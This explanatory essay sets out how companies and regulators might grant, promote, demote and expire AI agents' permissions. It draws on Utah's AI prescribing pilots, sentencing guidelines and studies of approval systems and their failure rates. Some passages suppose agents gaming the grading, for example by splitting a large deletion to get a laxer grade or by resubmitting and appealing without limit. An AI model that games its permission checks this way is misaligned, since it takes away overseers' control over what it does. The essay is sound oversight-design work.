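A common reliability target for high-stakes decisions is 0.8. Reaching it takes 10 ratings if r is 0.3, 16 if it is 0.2 and 36 if it is 0.1. The ratings have to come from different assessors and different cases, because ten ratings from one lenient supervisor, or ten reruns of one AI grader, repeat the same bias.

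### What sentencing guidelines did

US federal judges, whose disagreements Partridge and Eldridge had measured in 1974, came under sentencing guidelines in November 1987. The guidelines are a grid with 43 offence levels and six categories of criminal record. Each cell gives a range of months, and for most prison terms the top can exceed the bottom by no more than 25% or six months, whichever is greater. Judges could sentence outside the range only if they stated their reasons, which a higher court could review.

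Anderson, Kling and Stith (1999), in *Measuring Interjudge Sentencing Disparity*, compared judges who received cases at random from the same pool. Before the federal sentencing guidelines, the average sentences of two typical judges differed by about 17%, or 4.9 months. In the early years of the guidelines, the difference fell to about 11%, or 3.9 months. The percentage fell more sharply than the number of months partly because sentences became longer.

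In 2005 the Supreme Court made the sentencing guidelines advisory. Crystal Yang (2014), in *Have Interjudge Sentencing Disparities Increased in an Advisory Guidelines Regime?*, found that while the guidelines were binding, a relatively harsh judge gave sentences 2.8 months longer than an average judge did. After 2005 that gap roughly doubled. Disparity fell when the rules tightened and rose when they loosened, which is fairly good evidence that the rules caused the changes.

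Both studies compare judges' averages, though, so they measure level noise and don't show how much pattern noise the guidelines removed.

Critics objected that the guidelines moved discretion to prosecutors instead of removing it, because prosecutors choose the charges and negotiate the plea, which largely determines which cell of the grid applies. A judge gives reasons in open court, but a prosecutor who drops a charge usually doesn't have to give any. In a permission system, whoever labels the request has the prosecutor's role. If deletions of up to 50 files get a 3 and larger ones get a 2, an agent that can split a large deletion into smaller requests has some of the company's discretion, because it can choose which grade applies.

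Alschuler (1991), in *The Failure of Sentencing Guidelines*, objected instead that the grid treats unlike cases alike. Drug sentences depended heavily on the weight of the drugs, so a courier who was paid a small fee could start from the same offence level as the shipment's owner, with only limited adjustments for role. A measure of disparity can't detect this fault, because it would give a perfect score to a grid that sentenced every offender to five years.

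### Utah's prescribing pilots

Utah is now testing staged permissions for an AI. Bruce (2026), in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*, reports that the state has approved an AI from the company Nolla Health to write first prescriptions for acne, with three stages of physician review. HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor’s Visit In One State* (2026) gives the number of patients in each stage:

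| Stage | Patients | Review | Nearest permission level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | First 100 | Before the prescription goes out | 2 |
| 2 | Next 400 | Weekly, after the AI has sent the prescriptions | 3 |
| 3 | All later ones | A monthly sample of at least 10% | Between 3 and 4 |

The AI's scope is narrow and doesn't widen as supervision decreases. The AI can choose from eight skin treatments and can't prescribe pills. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*, it must also turn away or refer anyone who is under 18, is pregnant or has severe acne, exclusions the office calls hard stops. In the first stage, two physicians must independently approve each prescription.

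Holland & Knight's *Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare Pilots* (2026), a law firm's summary, lists two conditions for moving up a stage. The AI's prescriptions must match the physicians' decisions at least 95% of the time, and it must not miss any hard stops.

Even a perfect record would only set an upper limit on the true failure rate. By the 3 ÷ n bound, that limit is about 3% after 100 patients with no failures and about 0.6% after 500. The 0.6% figure assumes that the model stayed the same throughout and that the weekly reviewers would have noticed a bad prescription. For hard stops, n is only the number of patients who should have triggered one. If 10 of the first 100 patients were in that group and the AI caught them all, its true miss rate could still be as high as 26%.

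The 95% condition is looser still. If the first 100 patients settle the matter, the AI passes with up to five disagreements:

| True rate of agreement | Chance of passing |
|---|---|
| 97% | 92% |
| 95% | 62% |
| 92% | 18% |
| 90% | 6% |

The threshold reliably stops a poor system but also holds back a third or more of those that just meet the standard. It counts a needlessly cautious prescription the same as a dangerous one. It also needs to be compared with how often physicians agree with each other. If two physicians agree on only 93% of acne cases, an AI as good as either of them would usually fail. Utah could publish the physicians' agreement rate, because two physicians review each early case.

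Another company, Legion Health, has stricter terms for renewing psychiatric drugs. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy requires more than 98% agreement on the first 250 requests, which physicians review in advance, and more than 99% on the next 1,000, which they review afterwards. That allows at most four disagreements in the first stage and nine in the second. It makes sense to raise the standard for the second stage, because a mistake then reaches the patient before a physician sees it.

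TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* reports the first five months of an earlier pilot, in which an AI from the company Doctronic renews existing prescriptions. The AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and physicians agreed with 91% of those recommendations. It passed the other 28% to a physician, who thought it had been too cautious in 31% of them. Out of 100 requests, physicians therefore judged the AI too ready to renew in about six or seven and too cautious in about nine. This 91% agreement rate would not have met the conditions set for Nolla and Legion, though the three pilots cover different decisions. In most of the disputed renewals, the physician wanted more information, such as a laboratory result. Recommending renewal without that information is a less serious error than choosing a harmful drug.

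These physicians could see the recommendation they were reviewing, and they judged it using information the AI had gathered. Their agreement therefore can't show whether the AI failed to ask a question it should have asked.

Utah has since changed Doctronic's promotion rule. Originally, the whole list of nearly 200 drugs was to advance after 250 prescriptions in total, but now each group of drugs advances separately, after 250 prescriptions within that group. Under the old rule, a few common drugs could have supplied nearly all the evidence for promoting rare ones. A company makes the same mistake if it promotes an agent on its total record, because 250 harmless clean-ups are little evidence of how the agent will handle payments.

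Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy group, objects in its *Letter to Utah Office of AI Policy* (2026) that staged designs turn continuous human review into occasional review. This is true, and occasional review can miss faults. If a fault affects five patients in a month, a random 10% sample has only a 41% chance of including any of them. For twenty patients, the chance is 88%. Continuous review can also miss problems. Anthropic's testers approved most of the dangerous commands they were shown. Reviewing a tenth of the cases carefully may well find more faults than glancing at all of them, but Utah's pilots don't compare the two.

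### What a standing grant should record

Many organisations have no list of what their AI may do. Zeltser proposes one for security teams, and Zeltser (2026), in *The Security Autonomy Matrix*, cites a survey in which 39% of organisations said that they used generative AI for security informally, with no policy at all. The matrix has a row for each workflow, with columns for the AI's autonomy, the person who answers for it, the point where someone can step in, the remaining risk, and the events or date that reopen the decision. For the snapshots, the company's entry might look like this:

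| Entry | Content |
|---|---|
| Scope | Delete snapshots of the agent's own project, up to 50 a day |
| Level | 3 |
| Criteria | Each snapshot has a recorded owner, and a second backup exists |
| Evidence | 120 requests at level 2 with no correction |
| Configuration | Versions of the model, instructions and tools, for the agent and the grading AI |
| Accountable person | Head of the release team |
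| Returns to level 2 if | It deletes another team's snapshot, or a backup check fails |
| Expires | After 90 days |

Written criteria let an auditor check whether the grant met the company's own standard, which is much easier than judging whether it was wise. There is some evidence that they help. Assessors using Noel's checklist caught nearly twice as many errors, and Noyan's expert and model disagreed about "medium" sensitivity mainly because neither had a definition. But the checklist didn't improve the overall ratings, and the sentencing grid shows how criteria can leave out what matters most. The criteria for level 3 should therefore name facts that someone can look up, and the grader should be allowed to depart from them with a stated reason.

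Keeping scope separate from level makes it clear which of the two changed. An agent could go from level 2 to level 3 on its own snapshots, or stay at level 2 and gain access to another team's. If either change is recorded only as "promoted", nobody can tell which one caused later trouble. Zeltser likewise sets autonomy separately for reading, sending and deleting. The case for this separation rests mainly on reasoning rather than evidence, though Utah's change to the Doctronic rule suggests that regulators ran into the problem in practice.

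A record of inputs, configuration and reasons lets an auditor replay the decision. The record also has to show on whose behalf the agent acted. *Pegasus AI Studio* (Thareja, Rynge and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for scientific computing that gives each user's session a fresh credential, so every job an agent submits carries that user's identity and can't exceed that user's privileges. The case studies show the mechanism working but don't measure whether it improves decisions. Better records alone probably wouldn't improve them.

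### When users write their own rules

A company might instead let users set standing rules themselves. Yan tested this idea in August 2026 with 113 people from outside the software industry. Each supervised a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions. Eleven were necessary for the tasks. The other seven, such as reading the user's bank transactions or buying a $25 airport lounge pass, went beyond them.

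One group approved every action. A second group had an AI that allowed some actions and asked about the rest. The third group wrote four rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data.

| Group | Unneeded actions stopped | Prompts per person |
|---|---|---|
| Approved every action | 59.6% | 18 |
| AI reviewed first | 53.9% | 10 |
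| Wrote rules | 39.6% | 10.9 |

After statistical adjustment, the share of unneeded actions stopped was 20.1 percentage points lower among people who wrote rules than among those who approved everything (95% interval 8.1 to 32.1). The gap between the rule writers and the AI group was 14.5 points, but it was no longer statistically significant after Yan corrected for multiple comparisons.

Of the 140 rules that people wrote, 114 were "ask" rules, which postpone the decision until the moment of action. When prompted, the people who wrote rules approved 67% of the unneeded actions, compared with 40% in the group that was asked to approve every action. Of the 148 unneeded actions that went ahead, a person approved 133 and "allow" rules permitted the other 15.

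People who had written "never" didn't get any prompts, which could explain part of that difference but not all of it. In the rule-writing group, 19 of the 31 people asked about the lounge pass approved it. Even if the other four members would all have refused, the approval rate would be 54%, compared with 32% in the group asked to approve each action. Perhaps writing rules made people feel they had already dealt with the risk, but the study can't show why they approved more.

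The second group's result is just as relevant to level 2. Its AI referred all seven unneeded actions to the user, so it made no over-grants, but people then approved 46% of them. An audit of the AI alone would have found no errors on those seven actions.

These results should be read with caution because nobody's real money was at stake and Yan assigned the later recruits only to the rule-writing group. Yan also decided what counted as "unneeded". At least 84% of every group approved a call to the airport to confirm a flight, and many may have wanted the assistant to make it.

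Standing rules also depend on the AI that applies them. When Yan simulated "never" rules, the labelling model let through 14% of the tools the rules should have stopped. Asking the user whenever the model was unsure cut this to 11%, but raised the share of harmless tools that triggered a block or prompt from 4% to 7%.

### Granting permission for effects

A standing rule about commands has a gap. If an agent has permission to run a project's clean-up script, whoever edits the script can change what the agent may do. The approver built by Wu and colleagues judges effects instead. It works like this:

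1. It saves a copy of the agent's workspace, then runs the command there with the network off, recording what the command reads, changes and tries to contact.
2. A program cuts this record down to a short report of the effects that matter. The typical report is 0.9 kilobytes, against 62.5 for the full record.
3. An AI compares the report with the user's task.
4. If the AI allows the command, the changes stay. Otherwise, the system restores the saved copy and gives the agent a reason, so that it can try something safer.

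On SABER, a set of 682 tasks, 6.7% ended in harm with this approver, compared with 19.7% for the same agent with no approval and 14.8% to 21.2% under six existing systems. Wu and colleagues also replaced auto mode's classifier in Claude Code with this approver, keeping the agent and the approving model the same. On SABER, 10.0% of tasks then ended in harm, compared with 14.8% under the classifier. On the dangerous tasks with safe twins, the share was 6.9% with the new approver and 62.7% with the classifier.

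Observing a command's effects mainly prevented needless blocks. The AI blocked 1.0% of the safe twins when it observed the effects and 61.8% when it only predicted them, although the share of dangerous tasks that ended in harm was higher with observation (7.8%, compared with 3.9%). A weaker approving model also blocked far fewer safe twins once it had the report (4.9%, down from 53.9%), but harm rose from 25.5% to 33.3%, so the evidence didn't make up for weak judgment.

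The study also gives a reason for caution about level 3, where checking comes after the act. One of the other systems it tested let each command run and then showed the agent a summary of the changes so that it could undo them. The agent undid something in 66 of 102 dangerous tasks. Of the 36 tasks where it undid nothing, 33 ended in harm. A person checking the record might do better than an agent checking its own work, but could not take back a password that had already leaked.

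For a standing grant, the company could define the scope by effects, such as "may delete files that the build can recreate" instead of "may run the clean-up script". An auditor could then use the effects report to check whether each use stayed within the grant. This is an inference from tests on single commands, since the study included no standing grants. A tool could also behave well in the trial run and do damage later, and neither set of tasks included an attacker who tried this.

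### How long should an agent wait for promotion?

Small steps make the evidence for each promotion easier to interpret. An agent that jumps from level 2 to level 4 skips level 3, the only period in which people could watch it act without approval. Small steps let the company observe more of the agent's behavior, but that doesn't mean they prevent accidents.

A promotion threshold trades delay against over-granting. Suppose an agent makes 10 similar requests a week at level 2, and moves to 3 after a set number in a row with no fault. A fault restarts the count. If the chance of a fault is p and the threshold is n, the average number of requests before promotion is:

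((1 − p)^(−n) − 1) ÷ p

At 10 requests a week, that gives these average waits:

| Clean requests needed | Fault rate 0.1% | Fault rate 1% | Fault rate 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 3 weeks | 4 weeks | 7 weeks |
| 100 | 11 weeks | 17 weeks | 6 years |
| 300 | 35 weeks | 4 years | Practically never |

With a threshold of 30, even the worst agent earns promotion within two months, because it can keep trying until it has a lucky run. A threshold of 100 keeps out the worst agent, but the middling one earns promotion after about four months. With a threshold of 300, only the best agent earns promotion in reasonable time, and it waits eight months for a level it deserved from the start.

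How long an agent should stay at level 2 depends on how harmful its faults would be. Each extra request at that level requires one approval and prevents p faults on average, where p is the agent's fault rate, assuming that the approver would catch them. If the fault rate is 0.1%, waiting longer is worthwhile only if one fault is worse than having to make 1,000 approvals. That is plausible for payments but not for temporary files, so a single threshold would be wrong for most types of action.

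Much depends on that assumption about the approver. Anthropic's testers refused 13.6% of dangerous commands. If the company's approvers caught faults at that rate, an agent with a 5% fault rate would appear to have a 0.7% fault rate. Its chance of a clean run of 100 on the first try would rise from 0.6% to about 50%. Before relying on a clean record, the company should plant a few harmless fake faults among the prompts to find out how many its approvers catch.

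The company should also set the threshold before looking at any agent's record. Otherwise, someone who wants an agent promoted can always start the count after its last fault.

### Demotion, expiry and renewal

Demotion should require less evidence than promotion, because an unfair demotion means the company has to approve some actions unnecessarily, while an agent left with too many permissions can keep doing damage. In the Utah pilots, a severe adverse event must be reported to regulators within 24 hours, and every prescription then goes back to physician review. Auto mode takes a milder step by returning to manual approval after repeated blocks.

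Fast demotion can set back even good agents. An agent with a 0.1% fault rate and 520 requests a year has a 41% chance of at least one fault a year. If every fault sent it back to level 2 until it completed another 100 clean requests, it would spend about 11 weeks there each time. The company could reserve automatic demotion for faults that touch other people's data or can't be undone, and have someone review the rest. The case for making demotion faster than promotion is based on reasoning about the harm each kind of mistake does, and the Utah pilots don't test such rules against any alternative.

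An expiry date ends a permission that everyone has forgotten. Without one, a permission granted for a busy week in March is still in force in December, and Anthropic's figures on users' settings suggest that such permissions accumulate. Utah's agreements last at most 12 months, and the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy treats any extension as a new decision. Expiry dates also let an auditor count renewals. If all 200 grants due for renewal were renewed on the day they fell due, probably nobody reviewed them.

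A model update should end a grant early. The evidence is better here because Sunkavalli and others have measured how far a new version's grades can move on the same task. According to TechTarget, the Stanford health-law scholar Michelle Mello has a related worry that vendors can change a tool substantially after its approval without facing the same scrutiny again. Starting from nothing after each update would be excessive when models change every few weeks. A reasonable compromise is to drop the agent one level until the new configuration has passed the anchor set and a short run of supervised requests. The same should happen when the grading AI changes, since its old decisions no longer predict its new ones.

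### Appeals and second opinions

An appeal brings out facts that the grader lacked, such as a message from the other team giving up its snapshots. In Utah, patients can ask for a human at any point without giving a reason. Appeals also produce a record of under-grants, though a biased one, because some people don't bother to complain and some agents may appeal everything. The company should send each appeal to someone who didn't make the first decision, and log how often the result changes. If agents can appeal without limit, they benefit from persistence just as they would by resubmitting the request.

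Appeals won't reveal over-grants, because nobody appeals against getting too much. To find them, the company needs a second decision on a random share of cases, made by someone who hasn't seen the first. Strong evidence supports hiding the first decision. The noise audits show how much people disagree when they judge independently, and in Anthropic's experiment analysts who had heard the agent's view followed it 86% of the time. The Doctronic reviews, in which physicians saw the recommendation, would be more informative if some of the reviews had been blind.

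The share of grants that are re-decided can be small, but it has to be large enough to give a useful estimate of the over-grant rate. A company that makes 2,000 standing grants a year and re-decides 5% of them gets 100 second decisions. If none of them reveals an over-grant, the true rate could still be about 3%, or 60 grants. Drawing more of the sample from levels 3 and 4 would focus reviewers' time where an over-grant does the most harm, but the company would then have to correct for the uneven selection when it estimates the overall rate.
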